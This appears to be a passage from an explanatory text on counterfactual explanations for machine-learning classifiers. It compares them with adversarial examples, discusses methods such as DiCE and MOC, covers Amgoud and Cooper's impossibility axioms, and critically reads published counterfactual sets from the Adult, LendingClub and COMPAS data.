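People who attack classifiers also search for nearby inputs with a different prediction. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the two searches for models that are approximately linear around the original input. The method of Wachter and colleagues, with a squared Euclidean distance, then moves the row by

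change = (target score − current score) / ‖w‖² · w

provided that it reaches the target exactly. Here w lists the effect of each feature on the score. For the invented lender, each feature counts for one point per MAD, so ‖w‖² is 3 and each of the three features improves by two thirds of a MAD. This is the last row of the table above. DeepFool, a method for attacking classifiers, would produce the same row.

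The paper's proof contains a small mistake. It gives a particular weight on distance at which the results coincide, but with that weight, the paper's own formula leaves the lender's applicant at 3.33, which is still refused. The results match exactly only in the limit as the weight goes to zero.

Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible doesn't remove their resemblance to adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare C-CHVAE, which looks for realistic counterfactuals, with an attack that looks for realistic adversarial examples. Both search a generative model's compressed representation of the data. If they use the same generative model and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed, they solve the same problem.

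Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what the inputs mean to people. People can make sense of a change in salary but not of a change in 300 pixels. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees because an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant who earns more and pays off a debt has followed a counterfactual, while one who gets the loan by claiming two pets that don't exist has fooled the model.

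This difference is real but hard to check in a table. We can see that an altered photograph still shows a turtle, but we don't know whether an applicant who doesn't exist would have repaid a loan. Freiesleben expects fewer adversarial results in tables than in images, partly because tables have fewer features with simpler relationships and the usual distance measures favor changing only a few features.

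Freiesleben also defines a counterfactual as the closest row with a different prediction, because a more distant one may include changes that made no difference. By this definition, most members of a typical diverse set are not counterfactuals. But you can check for needless changes directly by undoing each one and rerunning the classifier. All three rows in Set B pass that test.

### Three ways to combine the properties

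A weighted sum turns the properties into one number. DiCE looks for the set that makes this number as small as possible:

mean hinge loss + 0.5 · mean distance − 1 · det(K)

The determinant det(K) rewards diversity. The hinge loss, which pushes each counterfactual c towards the desired class, is

max(0, 1 − z · logit(f(c)))

where z is 1 if the desired class is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The logit is the model's raw output before it becomes a probability. When the desired class is 1, the loss is 1 at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at about 73%. Mothilal and colleagues chose it because an absolute or squared loss would go on rewarding a rise from 80% to 99%, which demands large changes that the person doesn't need.

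The sets from the invented lender show what the weights do. Set A offers three nearly equal pay rises, and Set D three of very different sizes. If the logit is the lender's score minus 4, the MAD-scaled distances give:

| Set | Mean hinge loss | 0.5 × mean distance | Determinant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.004 | 1.246 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.606 | 0.727 |
| D | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.675 |

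Set D wins because two of its pay rises are so large that they incur no hinge loss. If the weight on distance rises from 0.5 to 0.6, Set B wins by 0.794 to 0.875, even though the applicant's situation is the same. The weights also have meaning only relative to the scale of the distance, and DiCE itself searches on features scaled from 0 to 1.

Mothilal and colleagues chose their weights by trying a grid of values and comparing the diversity and proximity of the results. They used the same weights for everyone because it seemed problematic to give people counterfactuals made with different settings. But this assumes that everyone wants the same balance between diversity and proximity.

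Ranking the properties in order of priority avoids having to weight them. For example, a method can look for the closest counterfactual among those in dense regions of the data, or find the closest one and then undo as many changes as it can. The order can change the result. For the invented lender with Euclidean distance, putting proximity first gives the row with three small changes, none of which can be completely undone without leading to a refusal, while putting sparsity first gives a single change of 2 MADs. A strict order also lets a tiny gain in the first property outweigh any loss in the second. Setting a minimum density or maximum distance avoids that, but someone then has to choose the limit.

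A Pareto front postpones the choice between conflicting properties by keeping every option that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) searches for such a front with four objectives: the gap to the desired prediction, the distance from the original input, the number of changed features and the distance to the nearest real row. Its method, MOC, mixes and mutates the features of a population of candidate rows and favors candidates that no other beats. When it has to drop some of these, it favors keeping those that differ most from the rest in their objective values or feature values.

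In one of their examples, a model gives a patient an 89% probability of diabetes. Each counterfactual below brings that under 50%. The last comes from Recourse, an earlier method for linear models.

| Counterfactual | Distance from patient | Features changed | Distance to nearest real row |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.10 |
| MOC 4 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.07 |
| MOC 5 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.04 |
| MOC 3 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.03 |
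| Recourse 1 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.09 |

The closer one of MOC's four counterfactuals is to the data, the more features it changes. Recourse 1 is not on the Pareto front, because MOC 4 changes the same number of features and is better on both distances. According to the paper, MOC 1 beats Recourse on all objectives, but by the printed values it is slightly further from the data.

A front can include options that minimizing a weighted sum would never select. Suppose one counterfactual has a distance of 1 and five changes, another has a distance of 5 and one change, and a third has a distance of 4 and three changes. None is better than another on both properties. Yet whatever the weights, one of the first two has a lower weighted sum than the third, so a person who would have liked the third as a compromise never sees it.

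However, Pareto fronts can be large. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, says that no single method is best and describes pooling the results of several methods and keeping the Pareto front. If that front is still too large, the ideal point method picks the option closest to an imaginary one with the best value on every property. Stefanowski says this requires no further information about the user's preferences. But it does need a common scale for the properties, and the scale acts as a set of weights. With the best of MOC's four values on each property scaled to 0 and the worst to 1, the method picks MOC 4, but it picks MOC 5 if closeness to real rows counts three times as much.

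No way of combining the measures can make up for what they miss. For example, the counterfactual MOC 4 lowers the patient's body mass index from 42 to 15, which is dangerously low.

Laugel and colleagues show how much a counterfactual can depend on the way properties are combined. They used two properties, Euclidean closeness and the estimated density of the desired class, to explain one randomly chosen prediction in each of two datasets. These were half-moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, with a classifier that was 99% accurate, and the Boston housing data, with a classifier that was 86% accurate. They tried a weighted sum of the two properties, closeness with a minimum density, density with a maximum distance, and each property alone. The resulting counterfactuals were widely scattered, near different parts of the decision boundary.

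This shows that the choice can matter a great deal, but not how often it does. Optimizing each property alone was almost bound to give different answers. The half-moons plot is clearer evidence than the Boston plot, which reduces many features to two dimensions with t-SNE and so doesn't preserve long distances.

### Diversity in criteria, feature values and actions

If different combinations of criteria give such different counterfactuals, a method can show several of these counterfactuals. Laugel and colleagues call this diversity in criteria, as opposed to diversity in feature values or in actions. Each of the three pairs of counterfactuals for the invented lender's applicant ranks first on a different one of these three kinds of diversity. Distances are Euclidean and measured in MADs.

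| Pair | Criteria: changes and distance from applicant | Distance between the two | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $60,000, or loan of $4,000 | 1 and 2.00, or 1 and 2.00 | 2.83 | Different |
| Income of $60,000, or three small changes | 1 and 2.00, or 3 and 1.15 | 1.63 | Partly shared |
| Income of $60,000, or income of $140,000 | 1 and 2.00, or 1 and 10.00 | 8.00 | Same |

The pay rise and the smaller loan differ most in the actions they require. The pay rise and the three small changes differ most in which criteria they do well on, since the pay rise is sparser and the three small changes are closer to the original input. The two pay rises differ by far the most in feature values, but the larger one is just a worse version of the smaller one.

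Laugel and colleagues classify 33 methods by the kind of diversity they seek. Of these, 24 seek diversity in feature values, including DiCE and MOC. MOC and three others seek diversity in criteria, and the remaining six seek diversity in actions. Yet Laugel and colleagues argue that diversity in feature values meets no particular need of the person concerned, except when a developer is debugging a model. Different actions are easy to see, but different criteria help only if the person can see the difference. An applicant can see how many changes a row requires, but not how dense the data around it are.

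### Does a set help when nobody knows what the person needs?

The main argument for a set is that it is more likely than a single suggestion to include something useful, but how much more likely depends on how different the suggestions are. Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance of being able to carry out any one suggestion. With three unrelated suggestions, the chance that at least one is feasible is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With three pay rises of nearly the same size, it stays close to 30%. The argument therefore supports varying the suggested actions much more than increasing the number of suggestions.

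Laugel and colleagues add evidence from teaching, where medical students who learned a complex concept from a single analogy were at high risk of misunderstanding it. This is some reason to expect that several counterfactuals would help people understand a model, though an analogy is very different from a counterfactual, such as a suggestion to borrow less.

One objection to offering a set is that it leaves the person with a hard choice, sometimes among many options. In a German Credit example from Dandl and colleagues, a 22-year-old woman wanted to borrow 5,951 marks over 48 months, and the classifier gave her a 41% probability of being a good risk. Their method, MOC, returned 136 counterfactuals, 82 of which raised that probability to at least 50%. The researchers summarized the counterfactuals in charts because a user might not want to inspect each one, but left open how people should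 choose.

Those 82 options are also similar to one another, since all of them shorten the loan and 86% change the amount. Dandl and colleagues point out that if otherwise different counterfactuals change the same feature, people may be more confident that it matters. A short set chosen for variety could hide this repetition.

The reply is strongest against sets whose options trade off the criteria differently. Someone who can't say how much sparsity they would give up for plausibility won't find it easier to decide from ten rows of figures. Applicants can more easily choose between a smaller loan and two years of saving, because they know their own circumstances and don't need to understand the model. Overload is also a bigger problem with 82 rows than with three. But a short list may leave out the one option the person could have used, and these arguments don't establish how long the list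 should be.

Another possibility is to ask people which changes are feasible for them. DiCE lets them rule out changes or weight the features, and Mothilal and colleagues expect them to look at a first set, state their constraints and then get a more focused set. For example, someone may realise that they should have ruled out moving house only after seeing it suggested.

### What no explainer can guarantee

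In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) study what any method could guarantee for tables in which each feature has a finite number of values. In their framework, an explainer takes a classifier and a row and returns explanations, each a collection of feature values. They consider nine axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every row gets at least one explanation |
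| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Rows with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | Explanations use only values that the row already has |
| Coreness | Explanations use only values that every row with this decision has |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing all the values in the explanation with any others, and nothing else, changes the decision |
| Novelty | Explanations use only values that the row doesn't have |
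| Strong Validity | Every row with the values in the explanation gets a different decision |
| Weak Validity | Putting the values into this row changes its decision |

They prove that seven combinations are impossible. All seven include Success, so each is a price for always having an answer. An explainer that satisfies Success cannot also satisfy:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
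- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty.

Some of these conflicts are obvious. Feasibility and Weak Validity can't both hold, because putting values into a row that already has them changes nothing. The conflict between Novelty and Strong Validity is less obvious. Suppose a bank flags an application if the town on the form differs from the town in its records, and the only towns are Leeds and York. An application with Leeds in both places passes. Changing either one to York would cause a flag, but York in either place doesn't guarantee a flag on its own, because an application with York in both places also passes.

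The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate them with a program that suggests where to take a friend. It suggests the beach on hot days. It suggests the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing, or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it suggests the cinema.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every row with the decision has | For the beach: a hot day | No |
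| Sceptical necessary reason | Values of this row whose replacement by any others changes the decision | For a mild day and climbing: the mild day | No |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that rule out the decision in any row | Against the cinema: a hot day | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, using only values this row lacks | For a freezing day and reading: a hot day | No |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that change the decision for this row | For a freezing day and reading: skiing | Yes |

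Skiing is only a credulous reason, because it works on a freezing day but not on a mild one, when the program would still suggest the cinema. Nearly all existing methods return credulous reasons, including those that minimize a distance. Their counterfactuals are reliable for the exact row they describe but may fail if anything else in the row changes.

Two of the types always exist because the classifier must give at least one row a different decision. All the values of that row together form a global sufficient reason, and the values that differ from the original input form a credulous one. This guarantee no longer holds if a method has to leave immutable features alone, because every row with a different decision might differ from the input in one of them.

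Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. They infer this from research on human explanation and did not test it with users. Necessary reasons also help little in lending. Changing the features in a necessary reason must reverse the decision whatever the new values are, but the invented lender would still refuse the applicant if their income fell. This refusal therefore has no necessary reason, and neither does any other refusal that would stand if the changed features got worse.

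Proofs of this kind show that an explainer must give up some property, but not which one a particular person can do without. A refused applicant may need an answer above all, even one that holds only for their exact row of data, while an auditor may prefer no answer to one without a general guarantee. Amgoud and Cooper do not include plausibility, diversity and actionability in their axioms, but treat them as further criteria for choosing among explanations of the same type. Whether an applicant would rather borrow less or spend two years saving depends on personal circumstances that neither the classifier nor the axioms capture.

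## Reading published counterfactual sets row by row

Papers on counterfactual methods usually include a few example sets. When Mothilal and colleagues introduced DiCE, they noted that researchers typically evaluated counterfactuals only by inspecting such examples. They added measurements but also published sets for three people, one each from Adult, LendingClub and COMPAS. Like a case report in medicine, an example set can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for, but it can't show how common that problem is.

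It helps to ask the same questions about every row:

1. Does the classifier give the row the desired class?
2. Which features changed, in which direction and by how much?
3. Could these features change, and could they all change together?
4. Does the change make sense as a reason for a different prediction?
5. How does the row differ from the others in the set?

The reader can then judge the set as a whole, first for the person concerned and then for an auditor.

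Readers of a paper usually have to trust that its counterfactuals change the prediction. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) lists the rows that six methods returned for each of four breast cancer cases, gives the total change across nine cell measurements for every row, and labels the rows that fail. In the first case, the only row that doesn't change the prediction comes from a method called Feature Tweaking. It would otherwise look like the best row by far, because it changes just one measurement and has a total change of 5. The rows with the next smallest total, 8, do change the prediction, and each alters at least four measurements.

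### A young woman in the Adult data

The first person in the table from Mothilal and colleagues is a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school diploma. Their neural network predicts that she earns no more than $50,000, and the desired class is an income above $50,000. A dash in the table means the feature stays the same.

| | Hours a week | Education | Occupation | Employer | Race | Age | Marital status | Sex |
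|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 45 | High school | Service | Private | White | 22 | Single | Female |
| 1 | – | Master's | – | – | – | 65 | Married | Male |
| 2 | – | Doctorate | – | Self-employed | – | 34 | – | – |
| 3 | 33 | – | White-collar | – | – | 47 | Married | – |
| 4 | 57 | Professional school | – | – | – | – | Married | – |

The first counterfactual changes her to a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. She could earn the degree and marry, but changing sex and waiting 43 years is not reasonable advice for earning more. The change of sex would interest an auditor, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on sex, because three other features also change. Setting the sex back to female and rerunning the classifier would show whether that change mattered.

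The second counterfactual is the most realistic. Twelve years is long enough to get from a high-school diploma to a doctorate, and people do become self-employed. But she would still be in a service occupation, which is unusual for someone with a doctorate.

Every change in the third counterfactual could happen by the time she is 47. But it is an odd explanation, because the model predicts a higher income even though she would work 12 fewer hours a week. Presumably the white-collar job, the marriage or the extra 25 years outweighs the shorter week.

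The fourth is impossible because she would finish professional school and still be 22. Microsoft's *Open-source library provides explanation for machine learning through diverse counterfactuals*, which announced DiCE, gives "getting a higher degree without aging" as an example of a change that can't happen. An automatic filter could remove such rows.

As advice, the set contains one long-term plan and nothing she could do before she is 34. Even the plan is doubtful, because the model only predicts what people in the 1994 census earned, and changing its prediction doesn't raise anyone's income.

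An auditor learns more from the set. Marriage appears in three of the four rows, which Mothilal and colleagues reasonably attribute to a correlation in the data between being married and having a higher income. The rows don't support their other claim, that the set shows studying for an advanced degree can lead to a higher income, because they describe predictions and none of them changes education alone. Every row that adds a degree also makes the person married, at least 12 years older, or both.

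### A LendingClub borrower

The second person is a borrower whom the classifier expects to default. The desired class is repayment.

| | Years in job | Income | Open accounts | Years of credit history | Loan grade | Home | Purpose | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 7 | $69,996 | 4 | 26 | D | Mortgage | Debt | New York |
| 1 | – | $61,477 | – | – | B | – | Purchase | – |
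| 2 | 10 | $83,280 | 1 | 23 | A | – | – | Texas |
| 3 | 10 | $69,798 | – | 40 | A | – | – | – |
| 4 | 10 | $130,572 | – | – | A | Rent | – | – |

Some of these columns are easy to misread without their definitions. According to R Documentation's *Lending Club data*, LendingClub assigns the loan grade, borrowers report their own income and the purpose of the loan, and a value of 10 for years in a job means ten or more. The documentation of *loans_full_schema*, another sample from the same lender, states that such data cover only loans that were made, not applications. The person in this row has therefore already received a loan, so any advice on how to get one applies to a hypothetical applicant.

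All four rows improve the loan grade from D to B or A. The borrower can't make this change, because the grade is the lender's own assessment. As an explanation, it is also nearly circular, since it amounts to saying that the model would predict repayment if the lender had already rated the borrower a lower risk.

The first counterfactual also lowers income by $8,519, or 12%, and changes the loan's purpose from debt to a purchase. Both changes are possible, but it is strange for a lower income to make repayment more likely. The change of purpose could mean taking out a different loan or describing the same one differently on the form.

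The second counterfactual changes six of the eight features, and two of the changes contradict each other. The borrower has been in the job at least three years longer but has a credit history three years shorter. The fourth has a similar fault, because time in the job increases by at least three years while the credit history stays at 26 years. The borrower would also have to earn 87% more and move from a mortgaged home to a rented one.

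The third row could describe the same borrower 14 years later, even though it adds 14 years of credit history and only three years in the job, because 10 years in the job means ten or more. Its income is $198 lower than the original. Such a small difference is surprising because Mothilal and colleagues made these sets with the step that restores slightly changed continuous features. Rerunning the row with the original income would show whether the prediction depends on the difference.

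They describe income as one of the intuitive variables that the examples capture, but this is less convincing because two rows raise income and two lower it. They also say that the hinge loss keeps continuous features from ever moving to their maximum. This is true of income, which goes up to $200,000 in their data, but three of the four rows set the years in the job to 10, the top of that scale. They say that the examples don't require changing many features, yet the average is 4.25 out of 8 here and 3.5 out of 8 in the Adult set.

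Every row in the LendingClub set has a better grade, so for the borrower the set is close to a single suggestion that they can't follow, combined with various other changes. By one measure it is still as diverse as the Adult set, since the average pair of rows in each set differs in 60% of the features.

The same repetition is useful to an auditor because it suggests that the model relies heavily on the grade. Two more runs would test this. The first changes only the grade, from D to A. If the prediction flips, the other changes were unnecessary. The second holds the grade at D and lets all the other features vary. The quick introduction in the DiCE documentation describes this method of fixing one feature and varying the rest. If no counterfactual exists with the grade at D, a D is sufficient for the model to predict default. A search that finds none is weaker evidence, since it may have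 missed one.

### A bail applicant in COMPAS

The third person is the woman from the bail example at the start, whom the classifier expects to reoffend.

| | Prior offences | Charge | Race | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 10 | Felony | African-American | Over 45 | Female |
| 1 | – | – | Caucasian | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | – | Male |
| 3 | 0 | – | Hispanic | – | – |
| 4 | 9 | Misdemeanor | – | – | – |

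The first counterfactual, which changes only her race, gives the clearest evidence of the twelve in the three sets.

The second and third rows also change her sex or race, but they erase all ten prior offences too. Although nobody can undo past offences, a clean record is a sensible reason to predict that someone won't reoffend, so it may be enough by itself to change the prediction. If a woman with no prior offences and the same felony charge also gets the desired class, the change of sex in the second row is unnecessary. An auditor who counted three of these four rows as signs of bias would overstate the evidence.

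DiCE could easily produce unnecessary changes like these. Its search rewards rows for differing from one another, whether or not the differences help change the prediction. The clean-up step afterwards restores only continuous features, so an unnecessary change to sex, race or home ownership stays in the row.

The fourth row is easy to misread because it changes the charge from a felony to a misdemeanor and also removes one prior offence. Mothilal and colleagues say that she would have been granted bail if the charge had been a misdemeanor, without mentioning the prior offence. Changing the charge may be enough alone, or the row may be so close to the decision boundary that both changes are necessary.

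None of the four counterfactuals describes a change she could make before her next hearing, and Mothilal and colleagues agree that the set is of little use as advice. It could still help her contest the prediction. Her lawyer could check whether the felony charge is justified and whether all ten offences are really hers, and could object to a model whose output changes with her race.

Mothilal and colleagues conclude that, for an auditor, the set raises questions about potential racial bias in the model. One woman's row can't support much more than that, but it is a good reason to run the same test on everyone else in the data.

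### From 60 hours a week to six

A row can be valid and change only one feature yet still be a poor explanation. DiCE's documentation page *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* trains a random forest on the Adult data. One prediction it explains is that a married, self-employed salesman, aged 31 and working 60 hours a week, earns more than $50,000. The code requests the opposite class, so the "desired" outcome is an income of $50,000 or less.

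The first search returns two counterfactuals. In one, his working week falls from 60 hours to six. In the other, he is divorced.

The first counterfactual has him work less, which makes sense because the target class is low income. A reader who thought the target was high income would find it absurd. Even with the right target, few people would call the size of the change sensible, and it is far larger than it needs to be. Other searches on the same page find three other single changes that lead the forest to predict a low income: turning 32, taking a blue-collar job, or having his race changed from "Other" to "White".

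An auditor would be more interested in the counterfactual in which he turns 32. There is no obvious reason why that should lower anyone's predicted income, so the model's predictions may be erratic for inputs close to his. Someone who saw only the first set would instead think it takes a drastic change to move him out of the high-income class.

The divorce also shows that this forest's prediction depends on marital status, at least for this man, because the prediction flips when nothing else changes. The set for the young woman did not show this because marriage always came with other changes.

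Other sets in the documentation fail different questions:

- For a man of 27, one search returns four rows that all give him an associate degree and differ only in his age, which is 61, 67, 72 or 87. He gets one suggestion four times.
- In a later set for the same man, the outcome column of one row shows no change, although the heading announces a new outcome. Either the row is invalid or the display is wrong.
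- The quick introduction explains that changing a person's age from 22 to 20 is not feasible. Further down, it prints counterfactuals in which a man of 50 is 23 or 17.

### A feature can change without mattering

Counterfactuals may often change a feature that the model doesn't use. The quick introduction happens to provide a test of this. Its code passes only the six categorical features to the classifier, and scikit-learn, the library it uses, drops the other columns by default, so age and working hours can't affect any of the predictions.

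DiCE then generates counterfactuals for 20 people and reports how often each feature changed, as a measure of its importance.

| Feature | Share of counterfactuals that change it | Can it affect the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 70.5% | Yes |
| Occupation | 28.5% | Yes |
| Marital status | 28% | Yes |
| Type of employer | 23% | Yes |
| Age | 20% | No |
| Working hours | 19% | No |
| Race | 7.5% | Yes |
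| Sex | 7.5% | Yes |

Someone reading these rows would conclude that age affects the model's predictions more than race does, even though age is not an input to the model. About one row in five would contain a change of age that has no effect on the prediction.

The remedy is to undo changes and rerun the classifier. This works best cumulatively, with each change left undone if the row stays in the desired class. Suppose a row raises both income and savings, and either increase would have been enough. Undoing each increase separately suggests that neither matters, because the other is still in place. If the income increase is left undone, undoing the savings increase too takes the row out of the desired class, which shows that the row needs one of the two.

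This test requires access to the model, which readers of a paper rarely have. They can still give more weight to rows with a single change, such as the COMPAS row that changes only race, because those rows don't need the test.

### What a handful of rows can't show

One row can prove that a classifier behaves a certain way, but not how often. The bail example proves that this classifier's prediction can depend on race alone, but it doesn't show whether that is true for one person in a hundred or for most people in the data.

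Even for a single person, a short set can mislead. The quick introduction first generates two counterfactuals for a married 29-year-old woman with a predicted low income. One makes her single and gives her a government job. The page later generates ten for the same woman, of which one changes her marital status and two change her sex. The short set made marital status look more prominent than it was and included no changes to sex.

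Readers also can't tell whether published examples are typical without knowing how they were chosen. Mothilal and colleagues calculated their measures on 500 randomly selected people per dataset, but they don't say how they chose the three people in their table. They left out German Credit for lack of space. They didn't necessarily pick flattering cases. The impossible degree at 22 doesn't flatter DiCE, while the race-only row makes the model look bad and the method look useful.

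Whoever presents a set can also choose the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a search. The salesman's first set contains the six-hour week and the divorce. A four-row set from another seed contains an 11-hour week, a change of race, a change of race with a 31-hour week, and a single man of 79. Someone who wanted to make DiCE look sensible or absurd could keep trying seeds until a suitable set appeared.

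Publishing averages beside the examples helps readers judge whether the examples are typical. In the four cancer cases, the rows from DiCE have costs of 12, 4, 15 and 22, against minimum costs of 8, 1, 4 and 9. The average ratio is 2.9, close to the 2.8 that Khouna and colleagues report for a much larger sample. Feature Tweaking fails in three of the four cases and in 93% of the sample. The cases are therefore fairly typical in these respects, though they make Feature Tweaking look slightly better than the full sample does.

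### What the reader brings to the table

How readers interpret the rows also depends on what they already believe. In the Adult set, a higher degree and marriage each appear in three of the four counterfactuals, always with other changes, so the evidence for the two is almost the same. Yet Mothilal and colleagues treat the degree as something that can lead to a higher income and marriage as a correlation in the data. They are probably right, but the distinction comes from general knowledge about education and pay rather than from the rows.

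Reading a set row by row is better for catching a model's strange reasons than for confirming its sensible ones. A model might use education only as a stand-in for age or family background, and its counterfactuals would still look reasonable, so readers wouldn't question them.

Readers can also be wrong about what is strange. A careful reader who didn't know what a 10 means in the LendingClub data would reject the row with 14 more years of credit history as impossible. A loan officer might find it normal for a borrower's grade to improve while their income falls, if the borrower has paid off other debts. People will disagree most about the fourth question, whether a change makes sense as a reason, because the table has no column that could settle it.

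### Turning examples into counts

Four precautions would make this kind of reading much more reliable. None of them requires new methods.

A researcher can choose people at random from everyone with the undesired class before looking at any counterfactuals, and fix the random seed, the settings and the number of rows per person in advance. Mothilal and colleagues had already generated sets for 500 random people per dataset, so they would have needed only the time to read a random sample of these.

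The sample doesn't need to be very large. If three random sets contain no race-only counterfactual, the true share of sets that contain one could be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. If 50 random sets contain none, the upper limit falls to about 6%. If 10 of the 50 contain one, the true share is probably between 11% and 33%. At four rows per set and two minutes per row, one reader can check 50 sets in just under seven hours.

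The second precaution is to write down the questions, and the rules for answering them, before reading. "Is this row realistic?" is too vague, whereas most people would agree on the answer to "Does the row raise the level of education without enough extra years to complete it?" Fixed questions also stop a reader from searching each row for anything wrong with it, which would make almost any method look bad.

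The third is to have two people read the rows independently, ideally without knowing which method produced them. Their agreement needs a correction for chance. Suppose that two readers each call 20 of 100 rows impossible and give the same answer on 86. This sounds impressive, but they would agree on 68 rows by chance alone, since both call most rows possible. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

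κ = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. At 0.56, the readers are interpreting some of the rules differently, and they should compare the 14 rows they disagree on before anyone relies on the counts.

The last step is to report counts for every question, including those that turned up nothing. For the twelve rows from Mothilal and colleagues, the counts would include four rows that change race or sex, including one that changes nothing else, and three that are inconsistent about the passage of time. These figures describe only the twelve rows, because the three people were not a random sample. The same counts for 50 randomly chosen people would estimate how often DiCE produces such rows for that classifier.

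Once somebody has written the rules, a computer can check every counterfactual for problems such as a degree gained in no time or a credit history that gets shorter. People are still needed to notice problems that nobody has written a rule for, such as a working week of six hours.

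## Checking feature changes against rules about the world

Most rules that a computer can check over thousands of counterfactuals fall into four kinds. The table gives an example of each for the Adult data.

| Kind of rule | Rule for Adult |
|---|---|
| Fixed feature | Race and sex stay the same |
| Allowed range | Working hours stay between 10 and 60 a week |
| One-way change | Age and level of education never fall |
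| Linked change | A new degree adds at least its usual years of study to the person's age, such as four for a bachelor's degree after high school |

Two of the four published rows for the single 22-year-old woman obey all of these rules. That count depends on the range chosen for working hours, which is a judgement. A minimum of ten hours rules out the salesman's six-hour week, but a minimum of five would allow it. The rule about degrees will wrongly reject a few rows, since someone a term away from graduating doesn't need four more years. Cheon and colleagues also use rules that keep a row's values consistent with each other. For example, a person without a savings account must have a savings balance of zero.

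Each count of rule violations should be reported as a share of all counterfactuals and as a share of those that change the feature in question. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 counterfactuals change education and 40 of those break the rule about degrees. The failure rate across all counterfactuals is 4%, which is how often a reader will see the problem. Among those that change education it is 40%, which shows how badly the method handles that feature.

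### DiCE's filter on Adult

In 2020, Mothilal and colleagues checked DiCE's counterfactuals for the Adult dataset against two rules: education can't fall, and a higher degree must come with a higher age. Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals changed education, and more than a third of those broke a rule, which means roughly 27% of all the counterfactuals failed. Most of the failures added a degree without making the person older.

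The problem was worse for people who already had a master's, professional degree or doctorate. According to the paper's text, as many as half of all their counterfactuals suggested a lower degree. According to the chart's caption, almost half of their changes in education were infeasible, which would be fewer counterfactuals. A high rate is unsurprising for this group, because someone with a doctorate can only change to a lower level of education.

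These figures probably understate the problem, because the age rule is so weak. For example, it would allow a 22-year-old high-school graduate to have a doctorate at 23.

DiCE's filter removes bad rows after the search, so the person gets a smaller set. If 27% of rows fail and the failures are independent, only about 28% of sets of four would keep all four rows. Users can limit individual features during the search, but these limits can't express a link between education and age. Mothilal and colleagues noted that building such links into the search would be more efficient, and later methods do this.

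### One change can cause others

A row can obey every rule in the table and still be wrong about what a person has to do, because changing one feature can change others. Karimi and colleagues showed this with salary and savings. The same problem arises for the invented lender's applicant, who earns $40,000, has $2,000 in savings and needs a score of 4.

Suppose that a person's savings are 10% of their income plus a personal amount that stays the same. Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of an action in three steps:

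1. Work out the personal amount from the current row. For this applicant it is $2,000 − $4,000 = −$2,000.
2. Apply the action, such as a pay rise to $53,333.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. Savings become $5,333 − $2,000 = $3,333.

The table compares the scores for three actions. It assumes that buying a home uses up all the applicant's savings.

| Action | Score if nothing else changes | Score after savings adjust |
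|---|---|---|
| Pay rise to $60,000 | 4.0, approved | 5.0, approved |
| Pay rise to $53,333 | 3.3, refused | 4.0, approved |
| Pay rise to $50,000 and buying a home | 4.0, approved | 3.0, refused |

The counterfactual with a $60,000 income raises the applicant's income by $6,667 more than necessary. An applicant who followed the one with a home would be refused again, even though it looks valid.

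Karimi and colleagues tested the idea on German Credit. One applicant, a 32-year-old man, wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual required him to wait six years. Their method required him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which by their causal model would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than their method's actions under logistic regression and 65% more under a decision tree. These results hold only if the causal model is right, and the researchers had assumed its structure and fitted its equations by linear regression.

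Their analysis also shows that "immutable" and "not actionable" are different. A credit score can change, but a person can change it only indirectly, such as by paying off debt. The loan grade in the LendingClub data is probably similar. A rule that fixed the grade would reject rows in which it improved for a good reason, and one that let it vary freely would accept rows in which only the grade changed. A better rule would let the grade improve only when something it depends on also improves.

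The main reply to the causal objection is that the causal graph, the diagram of which features affect which, is usually unknown. Karimi and colleagues concede this. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, add that observational data alone can't identify the graph. A wrong causal model can give worse advice than no causal model. In the lender's records, for example, income and savings might rise together because family wealth raises both. If the model wrongly assumes that income raises savings, the applicant who stopped at $53,333 would be refused, because the pay rise would leave savings unchanged.

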